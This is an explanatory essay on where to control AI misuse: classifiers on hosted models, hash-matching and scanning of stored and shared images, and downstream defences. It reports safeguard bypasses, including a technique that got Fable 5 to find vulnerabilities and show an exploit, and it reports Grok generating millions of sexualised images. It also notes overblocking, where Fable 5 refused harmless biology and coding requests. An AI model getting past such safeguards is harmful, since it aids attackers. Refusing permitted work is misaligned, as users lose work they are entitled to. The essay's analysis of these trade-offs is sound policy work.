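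Even an attacker who gets past the safeguard may get worse help. One attack on the earlier design cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%. Cunningham and colleagues find this only somewhat reassuring, because the gap between the two scores suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces the model's performance less.

### Correcting a mistake after release

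Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and had to repair it later that month. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past its safeguards that got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how to exploit one. The US government responded on 12 June with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched the model off for everyone.

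It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and it restored access on 1 July. However, the new classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. The 99% figure is for one known technique, so it gives little idea of how well the model would resist the next one.

### Grok in January 2026

A provider can have all the information it needs and still block very little, as xAI did with Grok. The two estimates of how many sexualised images Grok produced, 1.8 million and just over three million, differ partly because the lower one counts only images of women. The higher one, from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, is based on a large sample. If the sample was random, the sampling error would be only about 30,000 images either way. A bigger uncertainty is what the AI-assisted analysis counted as sexualised. Neither estimate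 measures how many of the people pictured had consented or how many of the images were illegal.

On 9 January X introduced its first restriction, a paywall that applied only to the chatbot. The chatbot's remaining users had to pay, but the paywall did not rule out any type of picture. On 14 January X announced limits on what users could ask for. Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, and X would block such pictures in countries where they are illegal.

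The two estimates cover the days before these restrictions, so they provide a baseline but don't measure the restrictions' effect. Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes on Grok's website in June, but that shows what people could still view, not how many new pictures Grok was making. Repeating the Center's sample after each restriction would have measured the effect much better.

### The European ban on systems without safeguards

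Filtering at generation happens only if the provider chooses to filter or the law requires it. British law left a gap here, as Ofcom found with the standalone Grok service. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now covers creation directly by adding two prohibitions to the AI Act, the Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Article 5(1)(bb) concerns systems that generate or alter CSAM, and Article 5(1)(ba) concerns realistic intimate material of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented.

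Article 5(1)(bb) has applied since 2 December 2026. It prohibits a provider from offering a system intended to produce CSAM. It also prohibits offering a general-purpose system if CSAM is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, users can get it without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must reliably prevent the outcome and correct any observed or reported misuse. A user breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making CSAM, so someone who makes lawful pictures with a badly protected system does not break it.

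The regulation's preamble lists measures that could count, including cleaned training data, refusal training, filters and abuse detection. To be adequate, they must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material, so a provider could not defend itself just by citing the number of requests it has blocked. The standard should also rise as the best filters improve. A system that behaved as Grok did in early January would probably fail the equivalent test for intimate images, because huge numbers of users got similar results with ordinary requests.

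How the rule applies to open-weight models is less clear. The preamble says corrective measures should be reasonable given how the developer released the system, and mentions open-source releases. Much will depend on whether regulators treat adding a small adapter as a significant modification. If they do, the developer of an image model that produces CSAM only with an adapter could fall outside the ban.

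Providers also need a legal route to test their safeguards against CSAM. OpenAI complains that it has no such route in the United States, while the European preamble accepts this testing where national law provides a defence for it.

*AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, the international association of hotlines that take reports of such material, notes that the ban will not remove anything already in circulation and that its effect depends on enforcement. The ban is too recent for anyone to know whether it reduces abuse.

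### What the provider cannot know

One objection to control at generation is that the provider sees the words of a request but not the situation behind it. This matters little for CSAM, which is illegal to make for almost any purpose, but more for intimate pictures of adults, which may be legal or abusive depending on whether the person depicted consented. A photograph does not show consent, so the European rules expect a system intended for such pictures to collect proof of it.

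Biology is harder still, because researchers and attackers may need the same help. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the examples of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that began with toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help that was not available elsewhere, so it launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked. When a classifier fires, a less capable model answers instead. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered this switch.

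In August Anthropic retrained the classifier with more detailed rules, which reduced these biology interruptions by about 85% in its tests. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, and the company acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use the model for their work. A refusal rate like the 0.05% of Constitutional Classifiers++ therefore depends partly on how much the developer chooses to block, and is easier to keep low when the classifier targets weapons than when it covers most of a science.

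Monitoring an account for longer doesn't always reveal what its owner intends. Anthropic's misuse report includes five cases of researchers who used Claude for advanced biology that could also have helped weapons development, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. The company banned their accounts but said of the researchers, "We do not assert that they intended harm", according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. The bans may have prevented serious harm or interrupted five legitimate projects.

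Providers try to supply the missing context through vetted access, which gives approved users a less restricted service. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a 2026 example. Fable 5.1 is open to the public, while Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards for users the company has vetted. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, run with the US government, covers professional research and development, and its Cyber Verification Program covers defensive security work. Public users can ask Fable 5.1 to find software vulnerabilities, but a less capable model handles requests to write exploits.

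OpenAI likewise reviews an institution's biosafety and security controls before granting access through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which accepts only selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a set of US organisations. Such arrangements help established laboratories, but a student or a small foreign team may have no way to apply. Vetting is also more reliable at establishing who someone is than what they intend. The scientists in Anthropic's five cases might well have passed a credential check.

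### Users who go elsewhere

A filter on a hosted model does not stop people from using open-weight models or the nudifier apps built on them. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, identified 8,029 AI-generated items in 2025, according to its report *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026). The count is not broken down by model, so it cannot be used to measure how much abuse the filters on hosted models prevented or moved elsewhere.

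The Grok episode is better evidence that filters on popular services matter even when alternatives exist. Open-weight image models and nudifier apps were already available in December 2025, yet people made millions of sexualised pictures once a large social network offered a free way to do it. Many of these users would probably not have installed a model or looked for a specialised app. The comparison is not exact, because a picture of someone in a bikini is milder than what most nudifier apps produce, and some users may have been editing pictures of themselves. But the episode suggests that a filter can stop many casual abusers, though determined ones go elsewhere.

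Determined users are the main worry with dangerous knowledge, so a filter's value depends on how far the hosted model is ahead of models without one. If Anthropic is correct that Fable 5 offers biological help unavailable elsewhere, its filter would be useful until other models catch up. In the June episode, by contrast, Anthropic checked the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that several less capable models could identify them too, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested could produce the one demonstration of an exploit. The new classifier withheld help that Fable 5's users could get from its competitors, and it interrupted programmers with harmless requests more often.

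## The case for control where content is stored and shared

An abuser who generates a picture on a home computer still has to store it somewhere, and usually has to send it through a company's service before anyone else sees it. Hotlines and the safety teams of large platforms therefore argue for controls on storage and sharing. A check on uploads works the same way whether the picture came from an open-weight model, a hosted model or a camera.

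Control at storage and sharing also requires the cooperation of relatively few companies. Hany Farid's *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* reports that the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) received over 21 million reports of apparent CSAM in 2020, more than 20 million of them from Facebook's services. Farid is a computer scientist who helped Microsoft build PhotoDNA, the most widely used tool for recognising known abuse images. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) shows a similar imbalance among messaging and email providers. In 2024 Meta identified 1.5 million items of CSAM linked to EU users, while Google identified 1,824. These figures measure detection and reporting, though, so a service that doesn't scan will report almost nothing however much abuse material its users exchange.

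### Stored files and shared files

Storage and distribution call for different decisions. A file in a cloud account may have no audience, but possessing CSAM is itself a crime in the United States and many other countries. In *Safeguarding Podcast* (Fairbrother, 2021), Farid said that offenders tend to hold hundreds or thousands of images, so a single match with a listed picture can give the police grounds for a warrant to search the rest. But a cloud account may also hold its owner's most private photographs.

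Distribution covers public uploads, private messages, search results and recommendations. A platform can block an upload before anyone views it. A search engine can drop a picture from its results, which makes it harder to find but leaves the original online. Platforms can also stop recommending a post without deleting it, which is useful when they are unsure about it. According to Farid, 70% of YouTube viewing comes from recommendations.

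Microsoft's *500 million friends against child exploitation* reported in 2011 that, after checking more than two billion images, the company had found over 1,000 matches in its SkyDrive storage service and 1,500 while indexing pictures for its search engine, Bing.

### How hash-matching works

The simplest kind of hash-matching looks for exact copies. A program such as MD5 turns any file into a 32-character string, and changing a single letter or pixel produces a completely different string. Two different files are extremely unlikely to match by accident, but resaving a picture breaks the match. After the 2019 mosque shootings in Christchurch, New Zealand, users re-edited and refilmed the attacker's video so often that exact matching would have missed many copies.

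Perceptual hashing recognises pictures that look alike. Microsoft has not published the full design of PhotoDNA, its perceptual hashing software, but *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (Steinebach, 2024) reconstructs the main steps from public information. The software first converts a picture to greyscale and shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels, which removes most differences in colour and size. It then divides the picture into 36 overlapping squares and measures the changes in brightness within each square in four directions. The result is a fingerprint of 144 numbers, each between 0 and 255.

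To compare an uploaded picture with a listed one, the service calculates the distance between their fingerprints, *a* and *b*:

d = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₁₄₄ − b₁₄₄)²]

Identical fingerprints have a distance of 0. If each of the 144 numbers differs by 10, the distance is 120, and if each differs by 15, it is 180. A service with a threshold of 150 would treat the pair at 120 as a match and the pair at 180 as different pictures.

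A higher PhotoDNA threshold catches more altered copies but also more unrelated pictures. Steinebach tested this on 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses. At a threshold of 150, PhotoDNA recognised nearly 99% of compressed or resized copies and produced no false matches between photographs. At 225, it recognised about 99.9% of those copies, but 0.3% of the photographs matched a different one. It failed on some other edits at any threshold that kept false matches rare.

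When a picture matches, the service can block it, close the account and send a report to NCMEC. Many companies have a trained reviewer check the match first.

### How a picture gets onto the list

PhotoDNA relies on a list of fingerprints to detect child abuse images, because the software itself cannot recognise a child or a sexual act. For the first list, in 2009, NCMEC chose images of children under 12 that showed an explicit sexual act, and three people vetted each one. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection also has three examiners verify every item. By 2021 the list kept by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British hotline, had more than a million image fingerprints, according to Farid.

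Services can recognise copies of a newly generated picture only after somebody has found it another way and examiners have confirmed that it is illegal. PhotoDNA's developers relied on offenders recirculating the same pictures, which NCMEC had seen them do for years and even decades. An offender with an image model can instead make a new picture for every exchange, and hash-matching would miss each one the first time it was shared.

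Victims can sometimes shorten the wait. Take It Down, a service run by NCMEC, lets people fingerprint a sexual picture of themselves on their own device and submit only the fingerprint. A teenager who had a copy of a deepfake could have participating platforms look for it without showing it to anyone. The service tells users that nobody can recreate the picture from the fingerprint, but *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) disputes this. Steinebach notes that experiments have recreated images from PhotoDNA fingerprints, although it is unclear how much of the detail came from the fingerprint rather than the software's training data. Either way, it would be safer to treat lists of fingerprints as sensitive.

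### Classifiers for new material

To find pictures that nobody has listed, a developer trains a classifier on examples that people have labelled as abusive or harmless. The classifier scores each new item, and the provider sets the score that triggers a review. Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly* calls classifiers "uniquely capable" of detecting newly produced CSAM. Google and Thorn offer them to other companies, and the chat platform Discord has released its own for free.

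Similar tools score conversations for signs of grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them. Yubo, a social app, uses automated detection for grooming and new CSAM. Its moderators took no action on 20% of automatically flagged cases in 2023 and 13% in 2024.

A classifier's usefulness depends heavily on how rare the material is. Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as CSAM, or 2.7 per million. The true rate is unknown, and probably higher, because Microsoft did not report using classifiers to look for new material. At 2.7 per million, a billion items would include 2,700 of CSAM. A classifier with 90% recall would catch 2,430 of them, but with a false-positive rate of 0.1% it would also flag about 1,000,000 harmless items.

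Only about one flag in 400 would be correct. At ten seconds per flag, a reviewer would need about 2,800 hours, nearly all of it spent looking at people's innocent pictures.

The European Commission's report obscures this problem by stating that Thorn's classifier can reach 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". Precision is the share of flags that are correct, while the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags. In this example, a false-positive rate of 0.1% gives a precision of 0.24%. To reach 99% precision with the same recall, the classifier could flag only about one in 41 million harmless items.

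Providers can make the classifier's flags much more accurate by using it where abuse is more common, such as on accounts that other users have reported. If 1% of the items in those accounts were CSAM, the classifier would correctly flag 9,000 items in every million and wrongly flag 990, so about 90% of its flags would be correct. This approach would miss new material in accounts that nobody had reason to suspect.

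### The claim of one error in 50 billion

Hash-matching appears to avoid the base-rate problem almost entirely. The European Commission puts PhotoDNA's false-positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion, "on the basis of testing". At that rate, a billion items would produce 0.02 false flags, and Microsoft would get one false flag about every five years.

The Commission's source for the 1 in 50 billion figure is Farid's testimony to the US Congress, *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers* (2019). Farid called it an "expected error rate" and did not describe a test. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, traced the claim to the same testimony and knew of no rigorous independent evaluation that confirmed it. The figure may have begun as a design requirement. In the 2021 interview, Fairbrother listed it among the demands discussed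 before PhotoDNA existed, and Farid agreed that those demands were "set up to fail".

Other published figures differ widely. The Washington Times (2010) quoted Farid as saying "less than one in 1 billion". ICMEC, an international child-protection organisation, gave 1 in 10 billion. Steinebach cites an NCMEC claim of less than 1 in a trillion, which he thinks may be unrealistic.

The best field evidence is Microsoft's 2011 report of no false positives in more than two billion images. With 95% confidence, that result rules out only error rates above roughly 1 in 670 million. Supporting a rate of 1 in 50 billion would take about 150 billion images without an error.

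It is also unclear whether the 1 in 50 billion figure applies to each upload or each comparison, since a service compares every upload with the whole list. If it applied to each comparison, a list of a million fingerprints would produce one false match in every 50,000 uploads, or 20,000 in a billion. Microsoft's result makes a rate that high less likely, because at 1 in 50 billion per comparison, even a list of 10,000 fingerprints would have produced about 400 false matches in two billion images.

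Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested PhotoDNA on unaltered pictures and found different pictures with matching fingerprints in sets of roughly 25,000 to 130,000, depending on the threshold. This shows that accidental matches occur, and the researchers expect a substantial number if governments extend scanning to very large numbers of private messages. The result doesn't show how many uploads a service would wrongly flag, because even 25,000 pictures form more than 300 million pairs, any of which could match.

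Some hash-matching errors have causes other than accidental matches. In 2024 Google's reviewers rejected 10 of the 1,834 items that its hash-matching had flagged in the EU. If accidental matches were as rare as 1 in 50 billion, it would take about 500 billion items to produce ten of them, so most of the ten may have had another cause, such as a picture wrongly included on the list.

### Encryption and checks on the device

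End-to-end encryption prevents a messaging company from reading what it carries, so it cannot fingerprint the pictures on its servers. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament and a leading opponent of message scanning, writes in *Chat control evaluation report* that the Commission attributes much of a 30% fall in EU-related reports in 2024 to messaging services adopting end-to-end encryption.

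One way around this is to check the picture on the sender's device before encrypting it. The phone can send a fingerprint with the encrypted message for the company to compare with its list, or it can do the comparison itself. In 2021 Apple announced a version of the second design for photos being uploaded to its iCloud storage service. Its cryptography would have kept the pictures unreadable to Apple until an account reached a set number of matches, when staff could review them. Apple said the chance of wrongly flagging a given account was less than 1 in a trillion per year, but it withdrew the plan after criticism from privacy and security experts.

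The IWF supports a simpler check, which it calls upload prevention, that blocks known CSAM before the phone encrypts and sends it. Farid also suggests using homomorphic encryption to compare fingerprints while the picture remains encrypted, but this takes far more computing.

The IWF's *EU Failure on Child Safety* argues that upload prevention never weakens encryption. The encryption itself does stay intact, but users choose encrypted messaging so that nobody else can inspect what they send, and a phone that checks each picture against somebody else's list is inspecting it. Adding a classifier could also catch some new AI-made images, but it would wrongly flag private pictures at a far higher rate than matching against a list does.

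### The privacy objection

Critics object first to scanning the private messages of people who are not under suspicion. Breyer argues that governments must prove such a measure necessary and effective before they suspend a fundamental right, and that the Commission put the burden of proof on the wrong side. The Commission conceded that its data were "insufficient to provide a definitive answer" on whether the scanning was proportionate, but still concluded that there were no signs that it was disproportionate. The Commission also could not link providers' reports to convictions.

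A second fear is that governments or companies will expand the lists. Steinebach points out that PhotoDNA works on any kind of picture, so replacing the list is enough to repurpose the system. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe experts' warnings that governments could use on-device scanning to find political dissent or identify whistleblowers and journalists. Users would have little chance of noticing, because outsiders cannot easily inspect a list of illegal images. *Do You See What I See?* (2022) observes that secrecy about PhotoDNA and NCMEC's database also prevents independent audits.

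Fingerprint sharing has already expanded to terrorist material, through a forum that Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2016. Farid wants more shared databases of "illegal, dangerous, and hateful content". People can agree far more easily on what counts as the sexual abuse of a young child than on what counts as hateful.

Errors can also ruin innocent people's lives. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) notes that many people use one or two accounts to sign in to a large number of services, so being wrongly flagged can have "devastating consequences". In the EU in 2023, users appealed against about 254,500 of Meta's decisions on child sexual abuse material, and Meta restored about 11,600 items it had removed. The restored items were 0.3% of everything it had acted on, but that figure leaves out anyone who was wrongly flagged and never appealed.

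### The hotlines' reply

The IWF replies that matching is a targeted check, because nobody sees a private message unless the system flags it. It says trusted organisations protect the lists under strict standards and that the law forbids using the tools against political content. Farid adds that online services already open every uploaded picture to check it for viruses.

The technology is comparable to virus scanning, but a virus scanner protects its user and doesn't report them to the police. There are also legal limits, but a legislature can change them, and nothing in the technology would prevent that. Independent audits would answer more of the objection. Farid recommends publishing the criteria for adding a picture and auditing the lists regularly. A list is easier to audit than a classifier because an authorised inspector can look at each item on it.

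The hotlines' strongest point is that the children in the pictures also have a right to privacy. Farid says survivors describe the continued circulation of their images as the worst thing after the abuse itself. Each blocked copy matters to them, even if an offender finds another elsewhere. But this argument depends on matching pictures that examiners have already listed, and it is a weaker argument for using classifiers on everybody's messages.

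EU law currently lets providers choose whether to scan messages. The exemption from privacy rules that allows this lapsed on 3 April 2026, and lawmakers restored it on 31 July. It covers hash-matching, classifiers and grooming detection, and it expires in April 2028 unless lawmakers agree on a permanent law first.

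## The case for defence against the end harm

A scanner can look for known abuse pictures because the files themselves are illegal, but many harmful uses of AI produce no such file. A fraudulent email can match an honest one word for word, so neither the company that hosts the model nor the company that delivers the message can tell from the text that it is fraudulent. Some researchers would therefore put most of the effort into protecting the target. They would strengthen the mail filters, software and checks on laboratory supplies that an attacker has to get past, whatever tool the attacker uses.

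### An email that could be marketing or phishing

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, are the best-known supporters of this view. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they use the example of phishing, in which an email tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might tell an employee that a project deadline is close and ask them to click a link. Nothing in the text is malicious, because the danger is in the linked web page, which the model that wrote the email never receives. A marketing department could ask for much the same email, so a model can avoid helping with phishing only by refusing to write emails.

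Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whether an output is harmful depends on how somebody uses it, and that the model usually lacks this information. They conclude that any safeguard in the model will both miss attacks and refuse honest requests, so defences against misuse belong mainly at what they call attack surfaces, the places where attackers use the output.

The conclusion also requires that more information be available near the target than to the model, as it is with phishing. A mail scanner can check where a link leads, a browser can block a known malicious site, and an operating system can prevent unauthorised access. These defences, which engineers developed over decades against human attackers, work the same way when AI writes the message.

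*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a longer essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes the attack step by step. The attacker searches social media for personal details, picks a target, writes the email and uses the stolen password. Each step looks ordinary, and only the attacker's software connects them. A developer could give the model more context, such as the user's personal data, to help it judge intent. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this because it breaks the basic security rule of giving a program no more access than it needs, and because attackers could then steal the data.

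They apply the same reasoning to disinformation. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarise true news stories, and a propagandist could then add misleading context. They cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading content on social media had 50 times the impact of false content.

The claim that the model lacks context is weaker for hosted models, whose providers can monitor accounts over time. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such monitoring is much easier than judging one request at a time, partly because an analyst can sometimes compare the requests with a real attack. The claim is also weaker for AI agents, which can carry out many steps on their own. If one agent researches the target, writes the email and logs in with the stolen password, the whole attack passes through one model. A careful attacker could still divide the work between accounts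 or use an open-weight model.

Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, on AI risk management, argues that making one component safer may not reduce harm. Its example is Hurricane Katrina. The recovery effort produced a $14.5 billion flood control system, but poor public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths. But a levee is itself a defence close to the people at risk, so the example counts against relying on a single mail filter as much as against relying on a safe model.

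### Avoidance, defence and remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a more systematic way to find these defences. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability without changing what the capability is or who has it. It compares this to adapting to a warmer climate, as opposed to cutting emissions.

"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides adaptation into three kinds. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or more costly to attempt, defence makes the attempt less likely to cause an initial harm, and remedy limits the damage that follows from that harm. In one example, a criminal uses AI to write personalised phishing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, steals secret documents and sells them to a foreign state.

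To avoid the attack, the company could make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and governments could make punishment likely enough to deter the criminal. To defend against it, the company could train staff to recognise phishing, and let only a few people open sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval each time. As a remedy, it could keep false documents on its servers to mislead whoever buys the stolen ones. The government could also discourage employees from going to work for the foreign state, which may need their unwritten know-how to use the documents.

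Bernardi and colleagues apply the same division to larger threats, including these two.

| Threat | Avoidance | Defence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made media that mislead voters | Criminal penalties; checks that account holders are human | Public awareness campaigns; tools that detect AI content | Open investigations; in extreme cases, a new election |
| Cyberattack on power, water or hospitals | International agreements on prosecution; better detection of intruders | AI tools that find and repair flaws; shared warnings | Backup power; rehearsed repair plans; compensation |

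They present these measures as illustrations and make no claim about how well each one works.

Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons for not relying only on controls over AI capabilities. The first is that training a model to a given level of capability keeps getting cheaper. The computing for OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, twenty-nine organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3 used. A rule covering every model above a fixed level of capability would apply to smaller and smaller developers, and perhaps eventually to individuals.

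The second reason is that safeguards fail when developers leave them out, users remove them or thieves steal the weights. The third is that controls also block good uses (the Misuse-Use Tradeoff).

Only the first reason directly shows that control weakens over time. The second problem gets worse as the number of developers grows, because more of them will choose weak safeguards. The third problem can shrink, as it did when Anthropic retrained its biology classifier and the new version interrupted far fewer harmless requests than the old one.

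### The adaptation buffer

If a dangerous capability is going to spread anyway, defenders need to know how long they have. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this period the adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). It begins when leading developers reach a capability, or can clearly see it coming, and ends when the capability is widely available. Toner wrote the essay partly in reply to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. She agrees with them that AI could make catastrophic terrorist attacks much easier, but disagrees that governments can keep models capable of this out of terrorists' hands indefinitely.

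Her reason is that a fixed ability, such as being able to help a novice make a bioweapon, gets rapidly cheaper to reach once one developer has reached it. Each new leading model, by contrast, tends to cost more to train than the last, so a government that wants to track the most advanced AI can watch a handful of large developers. Toner compares the falling cost of a fixed ability to what would happen if a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch the large stockpiles, but eventually anyone with enough land would come under suspicion, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

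Toner suggests that governments use the buffer to help operators of critical infrastructure prepare for the coming attacks and to encourage security companies to build the newest models into their products. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these ideas as a sketch.

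Developers can make the buffer longer by delaying the wide release of a capability, and researchers can do so by forecasting the capability earlier, for instance with trials that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. So Toner supports some upstream control, but as a way to gain time.

The buffer may be short. In 2025, Toner described a lag of months or years before openly available models matched the leading ones. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) puts the gap between the leading models and what the public can use at "at most a few months". That estimate includes hosted models, so an unrestricted copy may take somewhat longer to appear. A few months may be enough to repair a web browser, but not to develop a new vaccine or rebuild the control systems of a power grid. Kapoor and Narayanan see the short gap as a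 reason to invest in defences immediately. It is also a reason to value each extra month of delay, at least where the defences take years to build.

### What a model adds to existing risks

Narayanan and Kapoor also want regulators to judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people can already do with older models and other tools. They worked on a framework for this with a large group of researchers in 2024. The reasoning follows a sequence of questions, applied here to the open release of the first capable image generators and a teenager whose classmate makes a sexual deepfake of her.

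1. What is the threat? A pupil with no special skills turns a yearbook photograph into a realistic sexual picture.
2. How common is this harm without the model? People could already fake such pictures with editing software, but a convincing fake took skill and time.
3. Which defences already exist? Platforms can delete the picture and a court can punish the pupil, but hash-matching misses a new picture, and no platform can remove one that stays on a phone.
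4. What does the model add once those defences have done their work? It makes the picture quick and cheap to produce, for many more people and many more victims.
5. How hard is it to defend against the addition? It is hard, because the victim may be hurt before anyone reports the picture.
6. How certain are the answers? The direction is fairly clear, but nobody has good figures from before and after the release.

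Narayanan and Kapoor report that, under the framework, the marginal risk from open models was substantial for non-consensual intimate imagery but low for automated detection of software vulnerabilities.

The result depends heavily on the starting point. A new open-weight generator no better than Stable Diffusion would add little risk today, because abusers already have Stable Diffusion. A regulator who compares each release only with the previous one could approve a long series of small increases in risk. If each of five releases raised the number of attacks by 10%, none would look alarming, but together they would raise it by 61%. Comparing every release with the same starting year would avoid this problem.

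### When attackers adapt faster

The finding on software vulnerabilities dates from 2024, and the two researchers have since become less confident about cybersecurity. They originally argued that better tools for finding flaws favour the defender, who can test a system and repair it before anyone attacks. In their 2026 essay for the Knight Institute, they support this with the history of fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person can match, and anyone can download one, yet they became mainly a tool for defence. The researchers also admit that earlier transitions were painful. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

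In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (September 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that AI agents could plausibly shift the balance towards attackers. They said they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at tasks such as hacking, and called for urgent action. They still want most of that action to strengthen defences.

Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was more pessimistic the same month, warning that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). One likely reason is that a failed attack does the attacker little harm, while a faulty automatic repair can take a hospital offline.

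However, Martin also reports that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The number of attacks is a better measure of harm than the number of patches, although three months is a short period and some attacks go unnoticed. During security tests that summer, several companies' models broke into real systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. That fits the view of the experts in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), who think established security practices can largely control the risk. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine published arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, so theory alone is unlikely to settle the question.

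A broader objection is that attackers can usually adopt AI faster than defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly because organisations take years to adopt new technology. They acknowledge that an attacker can skip this process. But a hospital or a water company usually cannot, so the slow adoption that makes mass unemployment less likely also makes defence harder.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits apply to AI progress. The journalist Derek Thompson made a related criticism in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). As Kapoor and Narayanan summarise it, AI can develop abilities that even its developers did not expect, which would leave defenders little time to prepare. They reply that general measures, such as better patching, help against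 attacks nobody foresaw.

Some supporters of adaptation acknowledge limits to their case. Toner does not "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years amid economic and political turmoil. Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that his framework holds unless there is a sharp break, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. Someone who expects such a break soon therefore has a reason to want more control upstream.

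### Harm that nobody can undo

Bernardi and colleagues accept that some harms could be permanent if society reacts too slowly. Compensation and backup power cannot help people who have died in an epidemic, for example, so adaptation to such harms has to work through avoidance and defence.

Supporters point out that a defence can be downstream of the model and still act before anyone is hurt. A would-be bioterrorist needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, and suppliers can screen orders. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that the information was already on the internet, so a model added little. That part of the argument is weaker now if Anthropic is right about the biological help Fable 5 could give. An attacker would still need materials and a laboratory, but screening would have to stop nearly every serious attempt, because a single success could kill a great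 many people.

Control over weights has the same weakness, and *AI as Normal Technology* argues that relying on it would be more dangerous. If a government neglects its other defences and the weights then leak, it has nothing else to stop an attacker. This is a good argument against depending on secrecy alone, but it does not show that open release is safe.

An open release is also permanent, whereas a withheld model can be released later. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that government powers can become permanent too, and give the example of the FBI surveillance that grew after terrorists began using dynamite. But they also describe how the United States lifted its restrictions on encryption software after court rulings and government decisions, which shows that governments can reverse a restriction, even if they often don't.

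### Who pays for the defence

People who had no part in building the model often pay for defence. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that downstream defences impose "a great cost on the rest of society", partly because everyone has to learn to doubt realistic pictures and videos. They think AI developers should bear some of this cost but believe the law has no way to make them. In their 2026 essay, they nevertheless describe the lack of costs to AI companies as an advantage of resilience, their term for society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm.

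The organisations with the most to lose may not pay for security either. The Idaho National Laboratory, an American government research centre, warns that energy, water, transport, health and finance organisations have strong short-term reasons to stay connected and put off security, because the value of security is hard to measure until an attack happens. Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among those at real risk.

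They would use public money to help these organisations test their systems and to pay security researchers who find flaws in them. They also want whoever hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. In September 2026 they added that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do. That would help when an agent breaks into a system by itself, but it is less clear who should pay when a criminal sends a phishing email that a model wrote in response to a seemingly innocent request.

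Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has a poor record of funding and coordinating this kind of work, so their case depends partly on the government doing better. They also acknowledge that a restriction on a few AI companies is easier to put in place, but they expect it to cost more in the end and work less well.

### When making the picture is itself the harm

Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception to their argument for child sexual abuse material. This material is harmful whatever anyone later does with it, so no context could make a request for it acceptable, and they consider it important to train models to refuse such requests.

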